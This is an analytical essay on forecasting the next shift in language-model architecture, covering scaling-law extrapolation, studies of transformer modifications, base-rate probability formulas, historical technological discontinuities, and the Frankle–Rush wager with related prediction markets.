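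3. For each size, try several step sizes and batch sizes, for example in a four-by-four grid, and keep the lowest loss.
4. Fit a curve to each design's best losses, extend both curves to the budget of interest, and see which is lower.

Both designs are then tested for longer at one billion parameters, with 150 billion tokens of ordinary training and 10 billion tokens of longer texts. Wang and colleagues compare models only after the step size has finished shrinking, because the ranking can reverse while it shrinks.

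With the full grid, one design's ladder takes about 10²² FLOP, or 6,500 to 9,700 hours on one H100 at 40 per cent of peak speed. Training only one model per budget, with the established design's model size and settings, takes about 100 hours. This is reasonable for a small change, but those settings may be quite wrong for a very different design. The researcher also has to fit three numbers (the floor, the height of the curve and the exponent) to only five losses, so a bad fit is hard to notice.

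### A newcomer that overtakes

A design can lose every small test and still be the better choice at large scale. Suppose the loss can't go below 1.9 for either of two designs. At 10¹⁸ FLOP, the old design is 1.00 above this floor and the new one is 1.05 above it. Each gap shrinks as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.080 for the old design and 0.090 for the new one, so with enough compute the new design reaches a lower loss.

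| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss of the old design | Loss of the newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 2.900 | 2.950 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.592 | 2.594 |
| 10²² | 2.379 | 2.358 |

At 10²² FLOP the newcomer wins, and the old design would need 1.7 times as much compute to match it. The curves cross where the newcomer's faster improvement has made up for its 5 per cent handicap:

$$\left(\frac{C}{10^{18}}\right)^{0.090-0.080} = 1.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad C = 10^{18}\times 1.05^{100} \approx 1.3\times10^{20}$$

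The power of 100 is one divided by the difference between the exponents, so a small error in either exponent greatly changes the compute at which the curves cross. If the newcomer's true exponent is 0.085, the power becomes 200 and the curves cross at 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, so the newcomer is still slightly worse at 10²² FLOP. If it is 0.082, they cross at about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, far more than any training run has used so far.

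An exponent can easily be wrong by 0.005. If the measured loss at 10¹⁸ is right, an error of 0.016 in the loss at 10²⁰ is enough to cause this. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimated that the loss varies by roughly 0.02 between runs that differ only in random seed. Using five budgets averages out some of this noise, but not errors that affect all the runs.

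The predicted crossing also depends on the equation used for the curves. Wang and colleagues tried two equations on their two established designs. The first missed the best measured losses by an average of 0.11 per cent for one design and 0.13 per cent for the other, and the second missed by 0.48 and 0.62 per cent. In the invented example, an error of about 0.6 per cent of the loss, or 0.016, in one design's curve could move the crossing more than a hundredfold.

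### Rankings that changed with size

Kaplan and colleagues compared LSTMs with transformers in 2020, using the same web text and contexts of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs did as well as the transformers on tokens near the start of the context but worse on later ones. A test on short texts could therefore have missed much of the transformer's advantage.

But they compared models with equal numbers of parameters, so their result doesn't give a crossing point in FLOP. Whether models are matched on parameters or compute can matter. In the same paper, transformers that reuse their layers did slightly better than ordinary ones with the same number of parameters, but they needed more compute per parameter.

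A year later, in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested more than 40 changes to a transformer with 223 million parameters, using the same training settings for almost all of them. Most of the changes didn't help, although their inventors had reported gains. Most of those that did help were minor, made the model larger or slower, or had been developed in the same software the team used for its tests. The team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check its code, and the six who replied found no errors.

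This test predicted later adoption quite well. RMSNorm, SwiGLU and mixture of experts all lowered the loss, and leading open models later used all three. Product key memory (a large table from which the network looks up a few entries) also lowered the loss but never became standard. The prediction wasn't entirely independent of the outcome, since Noam Shazeer, who invented SwiGLU, co-wrote the paper.

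Testing a design at only one model size can't show how fast it improves with scale. For *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues therefore trained more than 100 models of ten architectures, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The table gives some of their losses. The last column is the slope of a line fitted to performance against compute, and a higher slope means faster improvement.

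| Architecture | Tiny | Small | Base | Large | XL | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2.47 | 2.02 | 1.75 | 1.61 | 1.49 | 0.54 |
| Evolved Transformer | 2.45 | 2.04 | 1.79 | 1.62 | 1.55 | 0.44 |
| Lightweight convolution | 2.50 | 2.10 | 1.95 | 1.76 | 1.75 | 0.32 |
| Performer | 2.88 | 2.44 | 2.23 | 2.16 | – | 0.25 |
| Switch Transformer | 2.01 | 1.85 | 1.66 | 1.56 | 1.62 | 0.23 |

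The Evolved Transformer, found by one of Google's automated searches, was ahead by 0.02 at the smallest size but clearly behind at the largest, even though it used more operations there. The small lead may have been luck, but anyone who tested only tiny models could have picked the wrong design.

The plain transformer had the steepest slope, and Tay and colleagues advised caution before spending a lot on a design that drastically changes attention. But two of the low slopes were misleading. The experiment measured how one version of each idea scaled, and later versions did much better. The Switch Transformer is a mixture of experts, and most of the largest open models now use one. Tay and colleagues had warned that they scaled up the largest Switch model badly. The Performer uses linear attention, and newer forms of it now fill about three quarters of the layers in Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3.

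In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the 2021 test with newer changes and larger models. They trained 19 variants of a Llama-style transformer with 1.2 billion parameters and compared their average scores on 12 benchmarks. After they corrected for testing so many variants, only two were significantly better than the baseline. One of these, HybridNorm, then failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts. The other, Softpick, which sets low attention weights to exactly zero, gained 0.9 percentage points.

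Even Softpick's gain is somewhat uncertain, because the team estimated the noise from only three baseline runs. A test that accounts for this gives a p-value of 0.0053, which is above the corrected threshold of 0.0026.

The ten models that finished training at 3 billion parameters were the baseline, seven promising variants and two known failures. Every variant stayed on the same side of the baseline as in the smaller tests, but the order of the promising ones changed completely. The small tests could therefore separate good changes from very bad ones, but they couldn't predict how the good ones would rank in a model less than three times as large.

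*Predictable Scaling* (2026) reports better results over similarly small increases in scale, though apparently not for language models. Its small experiments correctly ranked the changes whose effects were larger than the noise. They used 79 to 88 per cent less compute than full-size tests, so the full-size tests needed only about five to eight times as much.

### Who gets the tuning

Two of the changes that lowered the average score in the test by Zhao and colleagues are now part of leading models. HyperConnections, which carry several parallel streams between layers, lowered the score by 2.0 points, but DeepSeek-V4 uses a stabilised form of them. Attention residuals, which let a layer select from the outputs of earlier layers, lowered it by 6.1 points, but Kimi K3 uses them.

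The companies could be wrong about these changes, or the benefits may appear only in larger models. But Zhao and colleagues trained every variant with the same step size and schedule, which favours the established design because researchers chose those settings for ordinary transformers.

Narang and colleagues defend fixed settings by arguing that a really useful change shouldn't depend on careful tuning. They also tested 25 configurations of one design, the Universal Transformer, to try to improve its results. Tuning cut its loss from 2.40 to 2.265, which closed about 60 per cent of the gap with the ordinary transformer's 2.182, but only two of the 25 configurations helped at all. The argument for fixed settings is sensible for small component changes, which engineers want to add without redoing everything else. It is less convincing for a replacement architecture, because people have spent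 years learning how to train the existing one.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that small models need the most tuning. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of the combinations of settings came close to the best possible loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. They fitted curves to transformers with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on models with up to 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations at each size, they couldn't see any scaling law. With 64 the trend was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

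Poor tuning can also make a new architecture look too good. If it hurts the smallest models most, loss seems to fall faster with scale than it really does, and the extrapolated curve underestimates the loss at large scale. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), which compares architectures for particle physics, similarly warns that a badly tuned schedule can strongly bias a fitted curve.

Extrapolating from small experiments has already caused one expensive mistake. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues fitted a scaling law that led developers to train large models on too little text. Researchers later traced the error largely to how the team counted parameters, how long it let the step size rise at the start of training, and how it tuned small models.

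Lourie and colleagues recommend using small experiments to understand how a design behaves rather than to predict exact losses, because extrapolation compounds small errors. By tuning carefully, they found that normalising before each block works better as models grow, which the field had taken years to settle. They already knew the answer, though, so this is weaker evidence than a forecast would be.

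### Synthetic tests that take minutes

Before training a design on ordinary text, researchers can also test whether it can do a few simple things that language seems to require. Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024) introduced six such tests, called MAD, in *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*. In one, a model reads pairs of random keys and values and must produce the right value when a key appears again. One harder version adds irrelevant tokens, and another uses keys several tokens long. The other three test whether a model can copy selected tokens in order, compress a sequence into one vector, and memorise fixed facts.

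The team tested 21 designs this way, using models with only two blocks that trained in minutes. It then trained more than 500 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters to see whether the quick results held up. Designs with higher MAD scores generally had lower loss on real text. The scores tracked loss closely among improved versions of the same design, but less reliably between different kinds of architecture. This makes them less useful for finding a replacement, which requires comparing different kinds.

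The project did make one impressive prediction. Hybrids won both the synthetic tests and the larger comparison, and the best share of attention layers was 25 per cent at every compute budget. Qwen and Moonshot later built very large models with almost the same share. However, the 25 per cent figure came from the language models, not the synthetic tests, and engineers at Qwen and Moonshot may simply have copied it. Other companies chose different shares. For example, MiniMax-01 has attention in one layer out of eight.

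It is also hard to know which skills to test. *On Subquadratic Architectures* (2026) trained several recurrent designs on sequences of 128 tokens. One task, parity, was to work out whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. Gated DeltaNet scored 0.06 out of 1, while one version of xLSTM scored 1.00, even on sequences 16 times as long. Someone who relied on this task would have rejected Gated DeltaNet, which Qwen used in some of the strongest open models. Perhaps ordinary text rarely requires this skill, or those models' other layers make up for the weakness.

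Researchers still use MAD to test new designs, as in *Improved state mixing in higher-order and block diagonal linear recurrent networks* (2026). But they often choose different tasks or set them up differently, which makes studies hard to compare. *Tasklets* (Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) offers a shared set of tasks to fix this.

### Abilities that the loss can hide

Researchers who could forecast the loss perfectly could still pick the wrong architecture, because two models with the same loss can have different abilities. In the experiments by Tay and colleagues, the largest Funnel Transformer, which shortens the text as it passes through the layers, had the same loss (1.61) as an ordinary transformer with a quarter as many parameters. But on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the Funnel Transformer scored 68.0 and the ordinary one 78.3.

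Zhao and colleagues found an even larger mismatch between loss and benchmark scores. Replacing softmax with a sigmoid function, which weighs each earlier token separately, raised the loss by only 2.4 per cent but lowered the average benchmark score by 16 points. Lourie and colleagues instead rely on a 2025 finding that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, whatever their architecture. The Funnel Transformer is a clear exception, though the finding may hold for many other designs.

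Long texts are a particular problem for small tests. A model's average loss over 8,000 tokens is weak evidence of whether it can find one detail in a million tokens. Wang and colleagues therefore train their larger models on texts of 64,000 tokens and test retrieval separately.

Reasoning is even harder to test in small experiments. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained on 100 billion tokens of ordinary text fail even the simplest two-step reasoning task. If every design fails, the test can't rank them. Training on synthetic reasoning problems gives much clearer differences between designs, such as 90 per cent against 5 per cent, but nobody knows how well these differences predict reasoning in a large model.

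Gundlach and colleagues warn that an algorithm could do worse than its rivals in small experiments but better in large ones. If its loss follows a smooth curve, as in the invented example, a careful researcher can still detect the steeper slope. But small experiments can't show whether the curve bends above the largest budget on the ladder. Kaplan and colleagues saw such a bend at around 10¹⁵ FLOP, where two-layer networks overtook one-layer networks, and they left the one-layer networks out of their fit.

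### A forecast from 2017

Researchers could have tried this method on the transformer in 2017. Gundlach and colleagues' small experiments needed only GPUs of a type already available that year. In those experiments the transformer was well ahead of the LSTM and improving faster, so researchers would not have had to predict a crossing at a much larger scale. Based on the fitted lines, even a transformer that wasted nine tenths of its compute would have overtaken the LSTM at about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A single P100, the GPU that the transformer's inventors used, could do that much computation in about an hour and a half at 40 per cent of its peak speed.

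A 2017 forecast would therefore probably have picked the right winner. It would have been much less reliable about the size of the gain at large scale, because that estimate depends so strongly on the exponents. Researchers also had some reason to expect the gain to stay the same as scale increased, because a 2017 study by Joel Hestness and colleagues had found little difference in slope between architectures. With similar slopes, the transformer would have kept roughly the eightfold gain that small experiments show.

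The forecast would also have covered only the designs that existed at the time. The xLSTM, a recurrent network that matched the transformer's loss at equal compute, came years later. Google could have used the method to choose the transformer over the LSTMs of 2017, but not to learn whether a better recurrent network would have done just as well.

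## What can past shifts say about when the next will come?

Forecasters can use past shifts to estimate when somebody will invent a better design, which small experiments can't help predict. They work out how often shifts have happened, called the base rate, and assume that it will stay about the same. Reasonable ways of counting replacements of the dominant architecture in language modelling give about a 17 to 46 per cent chance of another within five years. The range is wide because there have been only one or two replacements to count.

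### From a count to a probability

If there were $k$ replacements in the past $T$ years, the chance of at least one in the next $h$ years is

$$P = 1-\left(\frac{T}{T+h}\right)^{k}$$

This formula comes from Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*. They wanted to repair an older method, Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of success on the next trial at $(S+1)/(n+2)$ after $S$ successes in $n$ trials. The trouble is deciding what a trial is. Suppose a region has had no earthquake for ten years. If a decade is one trial, Laplace's rule gives a 33 per cent chance of an earthquake in the next decade. If a year is one trial, it gives 48 per cent. The new formula gives the same answer in any unit of time, and it takes four steps to derive:

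1. Assume that replacements happen at random at a constant average rate $\lambda$. The chance of none in $h$ years is then $e^{-\lambda h}$.
2. Nobody knows $\lambda$, so give each possible rate a starting weight proportional to $1/\lambda$. These are the only weights that don't depend on whether we measure time in years or months.
3. Multiply each weight by the probability of the observed history at that rate, which is proportional to $\lambda^{k}e^{-\lambda T}$.
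4. Average $e^{-\lambda h}$ over the new weights. The result is $(T/(T+h))^{k}$, the chance of no replacement.

The first step is the weakest because it assumes that replacements are independent, so a long wait doesn't make the next one "due", and that the rate doesn't change as spending grows. The other steps allow for uncertainty about the rate. For example, two replacements in 26 years are compatible with rates from one every 5.5 years to one every 73 years (a 90 per cent interval).

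### Which events, and since when?

Early language models mostly used n-grams, which are tables of how often short runs of words occur. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues presented an influential neural language model in late 2000, Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues published a recurrent one in September 2010, and the transformer followed in June 2017. The count could also start with AlexNet in autumn 2012, when the deep learning boom began. The last column shows how long until the chance of a replacement would reach 50%.

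| Window opens with | Years to late 2026 | Replacements counted | Chance of another within 5 years | Even odds after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio's neural model, 2000 | 26 | Recurrent network, transformer | 30% | 11 years |
| Mikolov's recurrent model, 2010 | 16 | Recurrent network, transformer | 42% | 7 years |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 14 | Transformer | 26% | 14 years |

The 42 per cent in the second row is probably too high. A window chosen to start at an event is certain to contain that event, so Sevilla and Erdil advise against counting it. Without the recurrent network, the second row falls to 24 per cent. The first row already leaves out Bengio's model, and the third starts with an image network, so neither needs correcting. The three windows then give 30, 24 and 26 per cent, which are surprisingly close.

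However, Sevilla and Erdil also recommend adding one imaginary success to the count, because the formula otherwise fails for events that have never happened. They admit that this makes forecasts aggressive, and they leave it out of their own worked example on earthquakes in Chile. With the added success, the three windows give 41, 42 and 46 per cent. Adding it changes the forecast more than choosing between 14 and 26 years does. Counting Kimi K3 and similar hybrids as a replacement would have the same effect, because it would also add one to $k$.

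Some of the events in the table probably do not belong there. Bengio's network never displaced n-grams in most speech recognition and translation systems, and recurrent networks did so only in the 2010s. If we count only cases where one neural architecture displaced another in the leading systems, the transformer is the only replacement. The history could also start earlier, in the mid-1970s, when IBM researchers began using statistical language models for speech recognition. Two replacements in about 50 years give an estimate of only 17 per cent.

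The formula isn't much help with component changes, which have been so frequent since 2024 that another within five years is almost certain.

### Trials instead of years

Calendar years may be the wrong unit for predicting the next shift. If research effort brings new architectures, a year in which thousands of people look for them should count for more than a year in which dozens do. Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) provides a framework that allows for this. He developed it to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost.

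He treats research as a series of trials, any of which might succeed. The forecaster chooses when the trials began, what counts as a trial, the chance $1/N$ that the first one succeeds, and a number $v$ that controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. After $n$ failures, the chance of success on the next trial is

$$\frac{1}{N+n/v}$$

Laplace's rule is the special case with $N=2$ and $v=1$. If each year counts as one trial, the rule implies that researchers had a 50 per cent chance of building AGI in the field's first year and a 91 per cent chance of building it in the first ten. Davidson instead looked at how long other ambitious research projects took, and estimated the first-year chance at about 1 in 300.

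For architectures, we can set $v$ to 1, which gives even odds of success within the first $N-1$ trials. About seven years passed between Mikolov's recurrent model and the transformer, which suggests an $N$ of 8. After nine full years without a replacement for the transformer, the chance of one is 1 in 17 in the next year and 24 per cent in the next five. The corrected second row above gives the same result, because seven years plus nine years makes a 16-year window with one event. Someone who expected the transformer to last longer, with even odds of a replacement within 29 years, would get only 12 per cent for the next five years.

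A reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of Davidson's framework, objected that a "first trial" has no clear meaning, let alone a sensible probability. The objection is fair for architectures too, because the seven years come from a single case, and we could just as well use the 20 years after the LSTM's invention in 1997.

### Why the record fits several clocks

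Davidson's central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was 4 per cent when he defined a trial as a calendar year, 8 per cent when he defined it as a 1 per cent increase in cumulative researcher-years, and 15 per cent when he defined it as a 1 per cent increase in the compute of the largest training run to date.

He used percentages because of a model by the economist Charles Jones, which resembles the research equation that Whitfill and Wu use. In Davidson's version for compute, the quality of algorithms, $A$, improves as the compute of the largest run, $C$, grows, and $\phi$ again describes how earlier ideas affect the search:

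$$\dot{A} = \delta\,\dot{C}A^{\phi} \quad\Rightarrow\quad A \propto C^{1/(1-\phi)}$$

The second formula holds if $\phi$ is below 1 and the starting values are small. Each 1 per cent increase in compute then improves the algorithms by a constant percentage. Davidson also assumes that each 1 per cent improvement in algorithms has the same chance of producing AGI. Under these assumptions, the chance of producing AGI depends on the increase in the logarithm of compute, so going from 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP counts as much as going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶.

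If compute grows exponentially, its logarithm grows by the same amount every year. Compute for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024, according to Epoch AI, and at that pace every year contains about 142 increases of 1 per cent. With a growth factor of $g$ a year, the ratio in the base-rate formula becomes

$$\frac{T\ln g}{T\ln g+h\ln g}=\frac{T}{T+h}$$

The growth rate cancels, so the forecast is the same as with calendar years. The researcher clock also runs steadily if the number of researchers grows exponentially. Past replacements therefore can't show which of the three clocks is right. Gundlach and colleagues raise a similar doubt about estimates of algorithmic progress over time.

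Davidson's three estimates differ because he compared AI with other fields. He reasoned that the calendar estimate suited a field whose research effort grew by 4.3 per cent a year, the average for American research since 1930. The number of AI papers had been growing by 11.4 per cent a year, so he assumed more trials for AI than for an ordinary field and gave it a higher probability. His compute estimate also depends on how many trials he expected by 2036 and on giving half the weight to a late start for the trials. A count of replacements within language modelling involves no comparison with other fields, so measuring time by research effort or compute instead of years doesn't change the result as long as growth stays steady.

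The clocks would give different forecasts if the growth of compute changed. If it slowed to a doubling every year, compute would grow as much in five years as it did in 2.5 years at the old pace, and the figure in the first row of the table would fall from 30 to 17 per cent. If compute grew tenfold a year instead, that figure would rise to 42 per cent.

Epoch AI notes that compute grew on a markedly different trend before 2010. We could check whether architecture replacements sped up along with compute if there were dozens before and after that date, but one or two are far too few.

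### Does the rate itself rise with compute?

If each tenfold increase in compute brings the same expected number of architecture replacements, spending has only a weak effect. People who believe that spending brings new architectures may have a stronger effect in mind, in which the rate of replacement rises as compute grows. Davidson mentions an assumption that would produce this stronger effect, which is that each absolute improvement in algorithms, rather than each percentage improvement, has the same chance of success.

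The record since 2017 allows a rough test of such an effect. The calculation below is only an illustration and doesn't come from a published study. Assume that the rate of replacement is proportional to $C^{p}$, that compute has always grown 4.1-fold a year, and that one replacement was to be expected in all the years before mid-2017. The total number expected up to any date then grows in proportion to $C^{p}$. By December 2026, 9.5 years later, the total has risen from 1 to $4.1^{9.5p}$, so the number expected since mid-2017 is

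$$m = 4.1^{9.5p}-1$$

The chance of seeing none is $e^{-m}$.

| $p$ | Rise in the rate from ten times the compute | Replacements expected since mid-2017 | Chance of none | Chance of none if the earlier rate is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 12% | 0.95 | 38% | 51% |
| 0.1 | 26% | 2.8 | 6% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 58% | 13.6 | About 1 in a million | 7% |

If the rate had risen in direct proportion to compute ($p=1$), we should have seen more than 600,000 replacements since 2017, so we can rule that out. A very weak link, with $p$ around 0.05, fits the record well, but a constant rate, unaffected by compute, also fits.

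The "1 in a million" is far too extreme, because it assumes we know the rate before 2017. A single replacement could easily have happened even if the expected number was a third of one, or three. The base-rate formula can allow for this if we measure time in expected replacements instead of years. The period before mid-2017 then has length 1 and the period since has length $m$, so with one earlier replacement the chance of none since is $1/(1+m)$, shown in the last column of the table. If we also count the recurrent network as an earlier replacement, we square these chances and get 26, 7 and 0.5 per cent.

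Dividing the record at mid-2017 is also unfair, because that date comes right after a success. The split makes the earlier rate look high and the later quiet period look long.

The assumption of steady growth biases the test in the same direction. If compute grew by a factor of only 1.5 a year before 2010, a larger share of the one replacement expected before 2017 would fall in the distant past, and the implied rate in 2017 would be lower. At $p=0.1$, the number of replacements expected since 2017 would fall from 2.8 to 1.5, and the chance of seeing none would rise from 6 to 22 per cent.

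The test also relies on a strict definition of a replacement. If the hybrids of 2025 and 2026 count as one, the relevant probability is that of seeing at most one replacement, rather than none. This is 23 per cent at $p=0.1$ and still only about 1 in 55,000 at $p=0.2$, though that again treats the earlier rate as known.

Researchers could also have used the extra compute to find better designs that never displaced the transformer, because chips and software favour it. The test would miss that benefit.

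New ideas may also be getting harder to find. Under Davidson's alternative assumption, $p$ equals $1/(1-\phi)$, so a $p$ of 0.1 means $\phi$ is −9. Doubling the quality of algorithms would then make the next improvement of the same size 512 times as hard to get. Compute may therefore still be useful to researchers even if $p$ is small, because the search might have slowed much more without all the extra compute.

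### Jumps in other technologies

Language modelling has had few architecture replacements, so one could also look at technology in general. The largest collection of relevant cases is probably AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last updated substantially in 2020. It covers 38 trends, such as the height of buildings, the speed of crossing the Atlantic and the strength of chess programs.

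The investigators measured how many years ahead of its trend each advance came. For example, if a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. They called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to stand out.

Ten events produced large, robust jumps, including the first transatlantic telegraph cables, nuclear weapons and a superconductor discovered in 1987. On average, a trend had about 0.001 such jumps a year, which gives a chance of about 0.5 per cent over five years. This rate is probably too high for an ordinary technology, because AI Impacts deliberately chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, it started with about ninety suggestions of changes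 that might have been discontinuous.

The 0.5 per cent is so much lower than the base rates for architectures because one architecture can replace another without a large jump in performance. AlexNet changed how nearly everybody did image recognition, but AI Impacts found that its error rate was less than ten years ahead of the trend. That trend covered only two years of competition results. Chess programs also showed no ten-year jump in strength between 1984 and 2018.

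The transformer probably wouldn't qualify as a jump either. Its gain equalled nearly two years of ordinary progress by Ho and colleagues' estimate, or about six years using Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolated 352-fold gain. The comparison is rough, but both figures are well below the ten-year threshold. The AI Impacts rate is therefore a poor base rate for how often architectures are replaced. It is more relevant to whether the next replacement will bring a sudden leap in performance.

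The individual cases are more useful than the average. Grace (2020) explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* that some jumps happened when a steadily improving technology crossed a threshold. Early aeroplanes got faster every year, but they couldn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The first to do so, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best passenger ships. Intercontinental missiles brought a similar jump, which Grace suggests people could have predicted by watching how fast rockets were improving. This is a reason to track how quickly trailing architectures are catching up with the leading one.

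Jumps also tended to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in rate, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. Katja Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. The transformer may be a milder example of the same pattern, if its loss falls faster with compute than the LSTM's.

Money clearly mattered in some of the ten cases. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, though physicists had also found a new source of energy. The second working telegraph cable came eight years after the first, mostly because its promoter struggled to raise money after the first failed.

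But jumps haven't obviously become more frequent since 1800. Of nine robust jumps since 1900 (including those worth 10 to 100 years of progress), seven had happened by 1960, although the world has spent far more on research since then. This is evidence against a simple link between spending and sudden progress, but it is weak because the trends weren't a random sample and the investigators followed some for only part of their history. Grace leaves open whether a trend is less likely to jump when more people are working directly on improving it.

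## How have bets, prediction markets and experts judged the next shift?

Bets and expert forecasts can reflect knowledge of current research, which a base rate leaves out. The best-known bet on the transformer ends on 1 January 2027, and the man who backed the transformer will almost certainly win. Most other forecasts about the next architecture are too vague to judge right or wrong.

### A wager from 2022

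In 2022 Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush bet on whether a "Transformer-like" model will still lead in "most benchmarked tasks" involving language on 1 January 2027. Frankle, the chief scientist of MosaicML, a company that helps others train models, bet that it would. Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech who also worked at the AI company Hugging Face, bet that it would not. Manifold's prediction market *Is attention all you need?* reproduces the proposition they bet on.

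Rush explained his side to Chris Potts in the CS224U podcast's *Podcast episode: Sasha Rush* (2022). He was interested in S4, a state-space model that was doing well on several tasks and was a forerunner of Mamba. He had also prepared a talk on how transformers had changed in five years, and concluded that nothing important in their core had. The bet was on whether that would still be true five years later. He called himself an optimist about research and wanted to believe that someone like Albert Gu, working on S4 in a laboratory with a fairly small budget, could come up with something radically new.

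Yet in the same conversation Rush said, "I think I'm going to lose this bet." To train a very large model, a company has to plan years ahead, collect the compute and build the systems, so he guessed that companies wouldn't risk major changes even if a better architecture existed. He also worried that chip makers would build the transformer into their hardware, which would make alternatives even harder to explore. Potts described the high price of training as a tax on exploration. If they are right, bigger budgets can slow architectural change even when there is no shortage of ideas.

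Frankle argued mainly from history in Unsupervised Learning's podcast *Jonathan Frankle on Why New Model Architectures are Unlikely* (2024), as summarised by Tubegraph. Researchers had published countless small changes to the transformer and BERT, but the models of 2024 were still largely the 2017 design. He said that good architectures are very hard to find, and that moving from the LSTM to the transformer took roughly a generation. He considered it "ahistorical" to expect something to suddenly beat the transformer by a wide margin, though newcomers to the field tend to think the next big thing is coming soon.

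He had practical reasons too. In a 2023 interview with Latent Space, he said that many ideas from promising papers had worked poorly when MosaicML's engineers implemented them, which was partly why the company kept ordinary full attention in its own models. That experience is consistent with tests by Narang and colleagues, in which most published changes to the transformer didn't help. In Gradient Dissent's *Jonathan Frankle*, he said there was something "pretty fundamental" about self-attention, though he couldn't say what.

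The historical argument rests on a single interval, and Frankle himself weakened it by adding that nobody knows how far LSTMs could have gone with the same scaling effort. Rush's worry about cautious companies now looks too pessimistic, because Kimi K3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL both consist mostly of recurrent layers, and Nvidia's layers derive from Gu's work. Much of what Rush hoped for has happened, but he will probably still lose the bet.

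### Four weeks before the deadline

As of 4 December 2026, no model at the top of the major benchmarks is known to work without attention. The strongest known hybrid, Kimi K3, ranked fourth when it came out, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Because K3 doesn't lead, it wouldn't decide the bet even if Frankle and Rush agreed that it isn't "Transformer-like". For Rush to win, the leading closed models would have to be hybrids or something even less like the Transformer, the public would have to find out, and he and Frankle would have to agree that those models aren't Transformer-like.

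The proposition defines neither "Transformer-like" nor "most benchmarked tasks", which leaves plenty of room for argument. When Potts asked whether a diffusion model would count as a different architecture, Rush wasn't sure and said he would have to talk to Frankle. A Manifold trader who asked Rush about mixture of experts reported that it counts as a transformer if the experts are transformers. Potts joked that Rush could lose by being too generous. In the abstract of a later MLSys talk, *Do we need Attention?*, Rush called the wager "off-hand", which may explain why its terms are so loose.

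### 98 per cent or 64?

Two forecasting sites have run nearly the same question. Manifold users trade with play money, and the price of a "yes" share works as a probability. Metaculus users submit probabilities and earn points for accuracy. In May 2024, two Metaculus users, will_aldred and elifland, opened *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024), which has the same deadline as the wager.

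| Site | Date | Participants | Chance that transformers still lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | October 2024 | 13 | 72% |
| Metaculus | 2025 | 16 | 90% |
| Metaculus | October–November 2025 | 19 | 98% |
| Manifold | August 2025 | 126 | 56% |
| Manifold | April 2026 | 129 | 64% |

Both figures may have changed since, but a gap this large on almost the same question means at least one was a badly wrong estimate of the probability.

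Manifold's probability is lower, although its wording should make it at least as high. "Transformer-like" covers more models than "transformer", so Manifold's proposition is easier to satisfy.

Doubt over how hybrids would be classified explains some of the gap, but probably not most of it. Manifold traders asked early on whether models such as Jamba, which mixes attention with Mamba layers, would count, and one complained that the wager's page had no details. If traders were certain that either a transformer or a hybrid would lead, they could justify the remaining 36 per cent by assuming a 60 per cent chance that a hybrid would lead and, if one did, a 60 per cent chance that the judges wouldn't call it Transformer-like. Both numbers seem far too high for April 2026, when no hybrid was known to be near the top.

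Thin trading is a better explanation. Between August 2025 and April 2026, the Manifold market gained only three traders and about 2,000 units of play money in trades, twice what the site gives a new user. Anyone who trusted the 98 per cent could have bought at 64 and expected a profit of about 50 per cent within nine months. Hardly anyone did, presumably because the profit would have been in play money and the stake might have been tied up until January. The April price therefore partly reflected earlier opinions. For comparison, a base rate of two replacements since 2000 would have given the transformer about a 95 per cent chance of lasting from April until the deadline.

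Metaculus gives people a better reason to correct a number they think is wrong, because its scores depend on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Moving from 90 to 98 per cent gains $\ln(0.98/0.90) \approx 0.09$ if the answer is yes and loses $\ln(0.10/0.02) \approx 1.61$ if it is no, so it is only worth doing if the forecaster believes the true chance is above 95 per cent. But 19 forecasters is a small group. While the figure was at 90 per cent, Metaculus gave a range of 80 to 96.5 per cent, so its forecasters didn't fully agree. A forecast of 98 per cent also leaves only 2 per cent for a surprise architecture and an odd ruling on hybrids combined.

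One trader who had bet against the transformer sold the position because they expected researchers to mostly abandon the search for new architectures over the next few years and work on better reinforcement learning instead. If so, the transformer would keep its lead because people had stopped looking for an alternative.

### An earlier question and two longer ones

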